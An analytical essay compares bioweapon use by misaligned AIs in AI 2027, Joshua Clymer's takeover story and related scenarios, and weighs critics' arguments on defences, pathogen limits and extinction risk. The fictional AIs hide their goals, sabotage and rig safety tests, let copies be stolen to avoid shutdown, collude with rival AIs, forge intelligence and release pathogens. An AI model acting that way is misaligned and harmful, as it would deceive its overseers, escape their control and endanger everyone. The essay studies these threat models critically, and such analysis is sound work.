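# Bioweapons released by misaligned AI in AI 2027 and similar takeover scenarios

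## What the stories say happens

In several recent stories, an artificial intelligence (AI) escapes its makers' control and uses biological weapons while taking over the world. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes the attack in only a few sentences. In mid-2030, an AI named Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until almost everyone carries them, and then the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines, while robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival".

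Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the team's material into a narrative. They present AI 2027 as a forecast, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The year in the title was their single most likely date for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

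### The race ending

The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. This happened because training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could reward honesty only where someone could check it. Its goals are, roughly, to keep doing research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down, with little regard for human welfare.

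OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to it, which suggests it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. The evidence isn't conclusive, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government figures has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the story has a different ending for each decision. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running under restrictions, then shuts it down after researchers catch it lying about its work, and a small group of people ends up in charge of an obedient successor. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and humanity dies in 2030.

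Three steps lead from that vote to the attack. Agent-4, whose main job is to design the next system, builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It gains influence through ordinary office politics and lobbying, done extremely well, until officials can hardly work without it and the military has taken humans out of the loop. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, though in a somewhat different way, and the two AIs would rather bargain than fight. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants everyone to flourish but is actually loyal to the AIs that designed it.

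By the time of the attack, the AIs already hold most of the power. By the end of 2028, robot factories in special economic zones, which are exempt from ordinary regulation, produce a million new robots a month. By early 2030 they have filled those zones and large parts of the ocean. AI 2027 describes a "total capture of government and media", and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build on land where people live. Everyone in the story understands that the AIs could overpower humanity if they chose to. The narrator gives December 2027, two and a half years before the attack, as the last month when people had any plausible chance of steering their own future.

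Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way of its expansion. Nobody has rebelled or threatened to switch it off. For about three months it builds around the human population, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and then it "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment".

The AI waits so long because it puts reliability ahead of speed. A footnote to the December 2027 chapter gives this reasoning for Agent-5, and Consensus-1 later acts on the same principle. Starting to colonise space a few years late means losing only a tiny fraction of what an AI could eventually reach, whereas a rash move might let humans, who still hold the nuclear weapons and the physical advantage at that point, stop it permanently.

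A footnote to the brain scans in the 2030 passage reads, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." Another explains that the AI goes into space for resources, and that if Earth matters to Agent-4, it can preserve the planet and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. According to a third, Consensus-1 serves Agent-5 and its Chinese counterparts, and Agent-5 serves Agent-4, so Agent-4's tangle of research drives shapes what happens to the Earth. It becomes a planet of laboratories and data centres, where bioengineered human-like creatures, related to us as corgis are to wolves, sit in offices all day looking at results and approving of them.

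Early in AI 2027, the public worries about biological weapons. Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help. An outside evaluator finds a later public model, Agent-3-mini, alarmingly good at guiding amateurs, and the government believes that if terrorists stole it they would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. No attack comes. By Christmas 2027 people remember the bioweapon scare alongside predictions of mass disinformation and stock market crashes, all of which failed to come true, and they dismiss anyone who warns about Agent-5 as a Luddite. The following year the AI safety community is "the butt of jokes". Under Consensus-1, public trust grows with each week that passes without a disaster. The characters treat those weeks as evidence of loyalty, but they are not evidence either way, because a loyal AI and a patient disloyal one would both produce them.

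In the hopeful slowdown ending, researchers ask an AI called Safer-3 to tell them honestly the most dangerous thing it could do, and it describes a plan involving mirror life. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which scientists have warned immune systems might not resist. The plan remains a test result in that ending but is carried out in the second story.

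### U3's war

Pathogens play a much larger role in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a 2025 short story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Clymer calls the story a nightmare rather than a prediction. Halfway through, he admits that he is 22, has not seriously studied biology since high school, and is probably "wildly off" about how such an attack would go.

His fictional company is OpenEye, and his misaligned AI is U3. Like Agent-4, U3 picks up its goals in training and hides them. In March 2026 it stops being careful and secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres. It rigs the results of the safety experiments meant to expose it, then lets a spy steal a copy. Within months it is running in Israel, Russia and China and on scattered rented machines across the internet, where it earns money from remote jobs, trading and scams.

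U3 has little time and little physical power. Rival AIs, some of them loyal to their makers, are growing stronger, and one has already accused U3 of being misaligned, so U3 cannot wait for governments to hand it their armies. It also has no robot economy to fall back on, because in August 2026 humans still outnumber robots a million to one. It therefore chooses a route that Clymer describes as more violent than U3 would have liked. It plans to make a weapon that wrecks modern society, leaving humanity with as little physical control as U3 has, and then to rebuild industry faster than anyone else can.

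U3 makes the weapon in secret laboratories that it runs through shell companies. The human staff take instructions through earpieces and think they have joined an exciting start-up looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. When a laboratory animal dies overnight, they realize something is wrong but assume an experiment failed. The arsenal includes several kinds of pathogen, some of them mirror life.

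U3 does not rely on disease alone, because submarines and sheltered pilots would survive to strike back. So it first gets the great powers to fire their weapons at each other. It plants forged intelligence that convinces the United States that China is about to invade Taiwan, and convinces China that the United States is about to attack its AI supply chain. It then imitates a commander's voice and orders a US warship to open fire. Two weeks of war use up most of both countries' conventional long-range missiles, but the nuclear exchange U3 had hoped for does not happen.

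Then U3 releases the pathogens. Hospitals in 30 cities report mysterious fatal illnesses, and within a month the economy has stopped and agricultural land is rotting. The United States and China make an emergency peace, but it comes too late. When a fifth of the world's population is dead, U3 reveals itself to the surviving governments and offers vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China refuse, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and bombard the bases U3 has hidden around the world, many of which are decoys. The real bases depend on human labor. U3 has recruited criminal gangs and cult leaders, protected them in advance and put them to work on its production lines under constant surveillance.

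By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive. Four years later robots outnumber human labourers, and U3 could get rid of the rest. It keeps them alive because "a grain of morality" is left in it and keeping people comfortable takes almost none of its resources. The survivors live in glass domes with gardens and robot servants. Some of them recover and enjoy themselves, while others never do.

Clymer starts the war in July 2026 but dates the release to June 2026, "only two weeks after the start of the war". June looks like a mistake, because the other details point to late July or August. The laboratory work begins around March and takes about four months, the release follows four weeks later, and the survivors in their domes later brood over every day before September 2026. Whichever month is right, summer 2026 has passed without either the war or the release. That counts against the timetable,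 which Clymer said at the outset he did not expect, but it makes the mechanism no more or less plausible.

### Before and after the takeover

Set next to each other, the two plots share a weapon and little else.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | People are in the way of the AI's expansion | To win power before rival AIs and slow human institutions close the gap |
| AI's power before the attack | Government, media, military and a vast robot economy | Hacked data centres, money, hidden bases; hardly any robots |
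| Purpose of the weapon | To clear away a population that has already lost control | To break states and armies so that the AI can take over |
| Share killed | Practically everyone, most within hours | 97% within about half a year, from disease, hunger and war together |
| Need for human labour | None | Heavy until about 2031 |
| Fate of survivors | Killed by drones; brain scans in storage | Kept alive in domes under U3's rule |

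The most important difference between the two stories is when the weapon is used. In the race ending of AI 2027, the attack comes in 2030, after the takeover, so humans would have lost control of their future even without it. In Clymer's story, U3 takes over by using the weapon, and without it would remain a very capable computer intruder with rivals closing in. If somebody showed that engineered pathogens could never bring down organised society, U3's plan would collapse, while Consensus-1 would need some other way of killing people and would have an army of robots to help find one. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, calls the 2030 attack a "clean victory" and disputes it on grounds of defensive technology. His argument bears on the killing in the race ending, but on the takeover itself in Clymer's story.

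The two stories are closer to two versions of one idea from the same circle of people than to two independent opinions about the danger. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, two of the five people who co-wrote AI 2027, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for conversations that inspired his story. Both plots have a whistleblower whose warning makes headlines, a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, and an AI that directs human workers through devices they wear or carry. Matt (2026), in the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things*, lists Greenblatt as part of the team behind the sequel to AI 2027.

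### Other versions

The idea is older than either story, and in some versions the AI only needs to threaten to use the weapon. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI risk for many years, described a takeover in a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his account, an AI with a weapon able to kill most people can deal with states much as nuclear powers deal with each other, deterring them from attacking its hardware and bargaining for their cooperation.

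In the story at the centre of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable uses disease for a different purpose. It spreads an engineered illness that leaves people short of workers and dependent on AI for treatment, so they hand over more computing power and build more robots. Sable still needs human industry at that stage, as U3 does, so it would gain nothing by killing everyone at once. Humans go extinct later, after machines have taken over the work.

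Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has moved away from the 2030 scene in its later writing. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) reruns the plot with several companies close to the lead, and brings back Shulman's kind of threat. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it weeks before the President orders its shutdown. It then allies with the Chinese AI and has terrorist groups begin preparing biological weapons. The two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on setting nations against one another. So they use the arsenal to bargain with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to humans. They get three quarters of outer space, the humans and Elara-3 keep the Earth and the remaining quarter, and inspectors watch for further stockpiling. Nobody releases a pathogen,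 but the scenario's author, who signs as Steven, says in a note that the deal might just as plausibly have broken down into a world war and an attempted takeover, and that he followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model.

The actual sequel is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which recommends what governments should do. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that "someone" could misuse the technology that cures cancer to make bioweapons or mirror life. The remedy is to confine AI-driven industry to zones that the United States, China and other countries all monitor. That "someone" is presumably human, as was the feared attacker in the scare that characters in the race ending learned to laugh at.

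## Could defensive technology stop the attack?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the attack in the race ending would probably not work. Like most critics of AI 2027, he expects slower progress, but he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and asks why only the attacker benefits from it. According to a chart that accompanies the scenario, mind uploading and cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029. Yet a year later the same civilisation neither detects nor stops a dozen new diseases. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

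The defences Buterin has in mind include ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light (UVC), which remove airborne germs before anyone breathes them in, whether or not anyone knows about an outbreak. They also include constant background testing. Some devices would alert people to an infection within hours, while others would sequence genetic material in the environment to detect new viruses. Buterin also wants new ways of strengthening the immune system. He suspects that some gains would come easily, because it evolved when there were only 8 million humans, living mostly outdoors. Given everything else in the story, he would even expect a wearable device by mid-2030 that makes and injects treatments as its owner needs them.

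### Would it stop measles?

Buterin measures how these countermeasures affect the basic reproduction number, or R0. *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017) defines R0 as the average number of people a typical case infects when nobody is immune. If countermeasures push the effective reproduction number below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

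He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3 and a crude boost to immunity by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, near the top of his overall estimate of 10 to 20. He writes that a reduction of this size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Buterin doesn't show the arithmetic for measles, but it is simple. Epidemiologists have traditionally put its R0 between 12 and 18, according to Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*. The table divides that range by the factor by which each set of defences would reduce it, and does the same for a much less contagious disease with an R0 of 2.5.

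| Defences working | Cut in transmission | Measles (R0 of 12–18) | Less contagious disease (R0 of 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at Buterin's values | 18-fold | 0.67–1 | 0.14 |
| All, at the low end of his estimate | 10-fold | 1.2–1.8 | 0.25 |
| Clean air and immunity, no quarantine | 6-fold | 2–3 | 0.42 |
| Quarantine and immunity, no clean air | 4.5-fold | 2.7–4 | 0.56 |

So the claim about measles only just holds at Buterin's own values, and it fails at the lower end of his range.

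The third row matters most for AI 2027, where the infection causes no symptoms until the AI triggers it. If the monitoring equipment also misses it, nobody knows to quarantine, and the cut in transmission falls from 18-fold to 6-fold. Something as contagious as measles would then keep spreading fast, though a disease with an R0 of 2.5 would still die out. Losing the clean air would be worse, but filters work whether or not people have symptoms. Because the attack in the story evades detection, much of Buterin's case depends on whether monitoring would catch it. He argues that it could do so before anyone falls ill, because it looks for genetic sequences. With enough monitoring in place, he finds it hard to believe that a weapon could spread worldwide undetected.

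Inputs such as R0 are rough. Fu and colleagues estimated the R0 of measles from 172 blood surveys in 57 low- and middle-income countries and got values from 0.93 to 147. Fewer than 13% of the surveys had a central estimate in the traditional range. Where measles had an R0 of 36, an 18-fold cut would still leave each case infecting two other people, so defences that worked on average could fail in the places where a disease spreads most easily.

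The factor of 4 for clean air would also be hard to achieve. It means preventing three out of every four infections, so even perfect equipment would have to cover the places where three quarters of infections happen, probably including many homes. Starting with the riskiest buildings would help. The *blueprint final report* from MRC-IDE, an epidemic modelling group at Imperial College London, is based on a model in which a workplace near the top of the risk range is about six times as risky as one near the bottom. For households the ratio is only 2.5, so targeting the riskiest homes would help less.

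### Defences in 2026

Coverage in 2026 is far below that level. Filters are fairly common, but far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light meant to disinfect the air while people are in the room, is still rare. *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (Anderson, Lott and colleagues, 2026) calls it an emerging technology. *Far-UVC at 222 nm* (Langtree, 2026) describes a decade spent "between laboratory promise and empty ceilings".

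The buyers described in BlueDot Impact's *The Far-UVC Awareness Gap* mostly have a financial reason to prevent infections: hospitals, farms, homeless shelters, schools, the military and busy visitor attractions. Even they often can't afford lamps for the whole building. Infection Control Today (2025) also attributes the slow uptake to public scepticism, gaps in regulation and worries about commercial misuse. Researchers still debate the safety of far-UVC, and *On the Use of Far-UVC Radiation for Disinfection* (2026) reviews possible risks to skin and eyes alongside the benefits.

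Detection technology is also unfinished. When Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asked AI leaders in private what worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. They fear that AI will help someone make one before governments and industry have perfected ways to detect and prevent it. Axios adds that this isn't a likely scenario.

Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic for the present-day world on a short timeline, but replies that AI 2027 isn't set in the present-day world. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented on the general argument without having read Buterin's essay, doubts that faster technology would lead people to prepare defences in advance. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He also points out that even after Covid-19,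 governments didn't shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences.

That is a fair point about institutions, but they might act differently with a robot workforce that could refit a city in weeks. The 2026 record is stronger evidence against a defence in Clymer's story, where the attack comes that year, in summer.

### An attack that might fail

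The defences don't have to save everyone to be useful. Buterin expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do. He hopes that a high chance of the attack even partly failing would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose.

Good defences seem able to deter Consensus-1, because it waits longer than a human plotter would to be surer of success. But an AI that patient could wait even longer and quietly dismantle the defences, in which case deterrence would only delay the attack. Deterrence would work less well on an AI that is running out of time. According to a note in the AI Futures Project scenario with several competing companies, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally are more willing to gamble than most humans, because they expect the United States to overtake them anyway and think the potential gain is large enough to risk destruction.

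Buterin sets out three conditions for the defences to work. Local authorities, human or AI, have to run physical security, and they can't all be under Consensus-1's control. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

In the race ending as written, all three defenses have probably failed before the attack. Buterin thinks each could hold. Police and other security forces could stay local and use open-source technology if governments choose that now. He expects defenders to beat hackers in the long run, because developers can use AI to find and fix flaws before they release software. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, then superintelligence is much weaker than the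 scenario assumes. To resist manipulation, he wants people to have their own AI advisers that run locally and are loyal to them. It would be enough for the politicians, officials and programmers making the key decisions to have one in time.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers the essay almost line by line, and several other AI researchers comment below. His main objection is that the second-strongest AI isn't loyal to humans. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal advisers to give people.

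Kokotajlo also thinks a world could cure ageing and still have poor defences. The scenario doesn't say what happened to the other AI companies, but he imagines that in 2028 the leading companies bought them, partnered with them or drove them out of business. After that, nearly all new technology comes from misaligned AIs. They willingly supply the cures, and they could also fund and publicise plenty of defensive projects while neglecting the few that would get in their way.

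Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argues that if a particular defence were a real obstacle to the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a bad version. He doubts that having more companies would help much, because even hundreds of them would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeovers, replies that this kind of neglect leaves evidence. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask an early system such as Agent-1 for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back.

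Kokotajlo compares this to the public's position with OpenAI today. Many people want the company to push for rules that stop anyone using AI to concentrate power. He thinks that if outside experts listed the ten best ways to do that, OpenAI might well be doing none of them, and nothing would happen, because people can't agree on whether that is sinister or an ordinary difference in priorities. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thinks the comparison depends on who applies the pressure. A few non-profits might get nowhere with OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a real effect, and a company united against its own AI would be more like the second case. Kokotajlo accepts that. He had been picturing leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried junior employees. Davidson admits that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

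*AI 2027* gives some support to both of them. OpenBrain's researchers catch signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, much as Davidson would hope, but the committee votes to keep using it. The vote is close, and better evidence might have changed it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far defenders can lag behind the leading AI. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI and its company could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if they prepared early enough. But he fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI would sabotage their work or think of something they hadn't. He would feel better with several American companies within three months of the lead, though he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month delay "seems fine", since a takeover and building physical defences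 would both take years. He sees this as a reason to want several AI projects instead of one, because a single company's success at alignment could then protect everyone.

The scenario's dates support Davidson's point. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a rival six months behind would have two years to prepare. But AI 2027 also says that a century passes inside the Agent-5 collective during the first half of 2028. Agent-5 could use that time to get the rival's company bought or shut down before the rival reached the level where Agent-5 started. The rival would therefore have its two years only if somebody protected it while it caught up.

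More AIs wouldn't help if none of them could be trusted. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences would join forces against humanity and divide the resources they gained, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do in AI 2027. Davidson asks why they wouldn't side with humans instead, since a single defector could expose all the others. Humans also have laws and courts to make their promises believable, while an AI plotting a coup needs its partners to trust it despite its dishonesty. Finnveden likes the idea of offering the AIs deals but doubts they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a large share of all future resources would be enough to prevent one, he thinks it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer it. If the AIs were far smarter than us and started accusing each other, we probably couldn't tell which were lying.

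Kokotajlo grants that good defences could stop a single decisive strike and that real events would be messier than the story, but he doesn't think this would save anyone for long. France, for example, could protect its power grid from superhuman hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Defences against disease can therefore make the 2030 attack fail without changing who wins, unless a powerful AI is also fighting for the humans.

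### When there is a rival

The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether a trustworthy AI exists soon enough, and close enough to the lead, to matter. In the AI Futures Project scenario with competing companies, the trustworthy AI, Elara-3, starts only about a month behind. It catches up because the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elara-3's developer. Steven, who wrote the scenario, says Elara-3 turns out well partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He thinks honest AIs have an advantage because the truth is easier to defend than a lie and because humans may back them. But misaligned AIs can break the law without asking permission and can attack wherever attack is easier than defence. He thinks they would have won if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

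In Clymer's story, trustworthy rivals exist but make no difference. OpenEye's closest American competitors are four months behind, and the leading Chinese company is seven months behind. The trustworthy rivals warn that OpenEye's lie detectors don't work, but officials ignore them, reasoning that companies in second place will always call the leader reckless. Meanwhile, U3 breaks into data centres and replaces copies of Claudius, the AI that accused it, with imitations that share U3's goals. U3 leaves the best-defended centres alone.

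The slow construction Davidson points to hurts the defenders here. U3 plans and releases its weapon within a few months, far too little time to refit the world's buildings. An agreement between the United States and China also keeps the most powerful AIs out of the ordinary economy, where they might have sped up the work. The growing strength of U3's rivals leads it to attack early instead of deterring it.

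Even with more time, filters and lamps might not have been enough. Buterin says his argument doesn't cover mirror life, one of U3's weapons, though he doubts it could give an AI a sudden, clean victory and thinks it's easier to see how to defend against it. U3's victory is neither sudden nor clean, but its weapons ruin farmland as well as killing people. By January 2027, many of the survivors are starving even though they have found ways to filter their air.

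## Could pathogens kill everyone, and would an AI use them?

A superintelligent AI would still have to deal with slow shipping, failed experiments and people living in remote places. Several critics accept that such an AI could exist and be hostile, but doubt that it could kill everyone or would have a reason to.

The force of their objections depends on which disaster they address. An AI could kill a large share of humanity (mass death), take away people's power to decide their own future (loss of control, which need not kill anybody), or leave no humans alive (extinction). Public discussion often conflates the three. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes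 two similar-sounding estimates, only the first of which is about extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gives perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI disrupts ordinary life within a year, whether because people are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war.

The race ending contains all three outcomes. Clymer's story stops short of extinction.

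### Materials, time and secrecy

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could outdo the best humans at just about everything, but doubts common accounts of what would happen next. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) takes *AI 2027* as the main example and argues that people who write such scenarios imagine the physical world as a computer that a clever enough intruder can hack.

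Kaveh also blames a habit of thinking about the world as a chessboard. Someone playing a far stronger chess player can be sure of losing without knowing how, and AI safety writers sometimes reason about superintelligence in the same way. Kaveh thinks that even a superintelligence couldn't move the material for a machine civilisation across an ocean overnight, and that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being caught.

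The speed of the industrial build-out is easy to criticize. In the race ending, factories are making a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence arrives. That volume isn't outlandish, since the world's car makers already produce more than seven million vehicles a month, but they took a century to get there. Mines, power lines and machine tools all take time to build, and a superintelligence could shorten some of these delays much more than others.

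If Kaveh is right about the delays, though, Consensus-1 can kill people later, because it has no deadline and no serious rival. The AIs also did not need the factories to take control, since they did it through lobbying and office politics.

Secrecy is also less of a problem for Consensus-1 than for an ordinary plotter, because it already has official permission to build and needs to hide only what some of the equipment is for. A suspicious inspector would report to officials who depend on the AI for advice. The synchronised killing is harder to defend, because almost everyone on Earth, including herders and people in villages far from any factory, would have to catch the infection and then be exposed to the chemical trigger at about the same time. If this failed, millions could survive, although they would face an army of robots and no government would be on their side.

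U3 has none of these advantages. Its plan could fail if anybody exposed the laboratories, told the staff the truth or saw through the forged intelligence. A long plan like this is fragile, because ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only about a third of the time. U3's plan does survive one failure, when the nuclear exchange it wanted never happens. Even so, Kaveh's objection makes Clymer's takeover look much less likely, whereas in the race ending it mostly changes when the takeover happens.

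### Lethal and contagious

Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on computers and develops AI systems for designing proteins, has raised doubts about the weapon itself. He did so in September 2026, in a reply to the economist and blogger Noah Smith, who had warned that people could use AI to make a supervirus. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces long passages of Wilke's reply.

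Wilke argues that viruses face a trade-off between killing and spreading. Seasonal flu spreads easily among people, while H5N1 bird flu causes much more severe disease but spreads poorly among them. Epidemiologists have reason to worry about H5N1, but the trade-off has held so far. Wilke sees no good reason to believe that AI could combine H5N1's lethality with seasonal flu's contagiousness, because nobody has done the basic science. He considers the belief that an AI will work it out without long and expensive experiments religious rather than scientific.

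He accepts that someone might kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent, but he thinks an attack that kills millions is nothing to worry about for at least a few decades. He doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than Covid-19, which was already close to the worst a pandemic virus could do because it killed millions while leaving many others well enough to ignore it and pass it on.

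*What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes the same trade-off a little more cautiously, as very hard but not impossible to get around.

Smith was writing about human misuse, but a limit that comes from biology would also apply to an AI. The part of Wilke's argument that relies on research nobody has done yet applies less well, because it depends on how much research the AI can do. Consensus-1 inherits two and a half years of superintelligent science, which has already cured ageing, with automated industry to run the experiments. U3, by contrast, has about four months and some hidden laboratories.

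The race ending also separates infection from death as a possible way around the trade-off. Jetelina explains that a virus which kills its host can't spread widely, but the infection in *AI 2027* does no harm until almost everyone has it. The delay addresses that obstacle but not the one in Wilke's flu example, which comes from how the viruses work inside the body. Nobody has shown that a disease could stay harmless in billions of people and then kill nearly all of them at a chosen time, and it may or may not be possible to make one.

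Wilke's argument is more damaging to Clymer's story. Governments and armies survived Covid-19. If it really was near the limit of what a virus can do, a virus couldn't break the states that might otherwise shut U3 down, which is what U3 needs.

U3 doesn't rely only on viruses, and Wilke's trade-off may not apply to mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and they urged researchers not to create any. They also judged that making such bacteria was at least a decade away. Mirror life remains hypothetical in 2026. The warning gives some support to Clymer's picture of rotting farmland and sick people, but almost none to the idea that an AI could have the organisms ready within a few months in 2026. Mirror bacteria would fit better in the race ending, which includes years of superhuman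 research, though the AI there uses something else.

The viruses that AI had designed by summer 2026 were far less dangerous. An August article in Scientific American described some that were more than 90% similar to known viruses and harmful only to the bacterium *E. coli*. The AI model that designed them had not been trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. The article warned that the technology was advancing much faster than regulation and that the precautions were largely voluntary.

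After an AI designs a weapon, somebody still has to make it. Safety assessments often count on the need for tacit knowledge, practical laboratory skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that it is much of one. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry and built a bomb, and argue that language models can describe what made such projects succeed. They also asked three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and judged the guidance accurate.

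Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding probably understates what they can explain. But an accurate explanation is weaker evidence than a novice who follows it successfully. Jetelina considers it an open question how much knowledge matters compared with hands-on skill, equipment and repeated attempts, and she expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. In the same article, she mentions five cases Anthropic published of people using its model Claude for work related to biological weapons. Several of these users were trying to get around the trade-off between lethality and contagion. Anthropic banned the accounts. Jetelina notes that Claude had sped up the users' learning, but they would still have needed to do the physical work.

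If Brent and McKelvey are right, U3's use of staff who get expert instructions through earpieces is more plausible. Their paper doesn't address Wilke's deeper objection, because helping someone make a known virus is a different problem from discovering how to make an unprecedented one. Consensus-1 has robots, so it hardly needs human skill.

### The last survivors

Even a weapon that worked would have to reach everyone. RAND examined this in a separate study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

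Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Then they looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

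A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. In Clymer's story, 3% of humanity survives, or roughly 250 million people, about 300 times as many as would survive that disease.

The team placed pathogens between the other two threats, nuclear war, which seemed unlikely to kill everyone, and deliberate heating of the planet with potent industrial gases, which seemed able to. It concluded that a combination of several pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them by other means. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but according to passages from the report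 in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not decide whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out either. The report adds that an attacker might combine methods, or that a small group of survivors might die in a later natural disaster.

The race ending accounts for isolated communities. The infection is silent, so people get no warning to isolate, and drones find those it misses. U3's diseases make people visibly ill, so many others have time to hide.

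RAND also lists four capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction and concludes that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The two fictional AIs compare as follows.

| What the AI would need | Consensus-1 | U3 |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Wants people out of its way, and kills survivors | Wants control, and keeps survivors |
| Control of the necessary physical systems | Factories, robots and the military | Secret laboratories and bases with human staff |
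| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Public trust and control of the media | Shell companies, forged intelligence and imitated voices |
| The ability to carry on without people | A complete robot economy | Missing until about 2031 |

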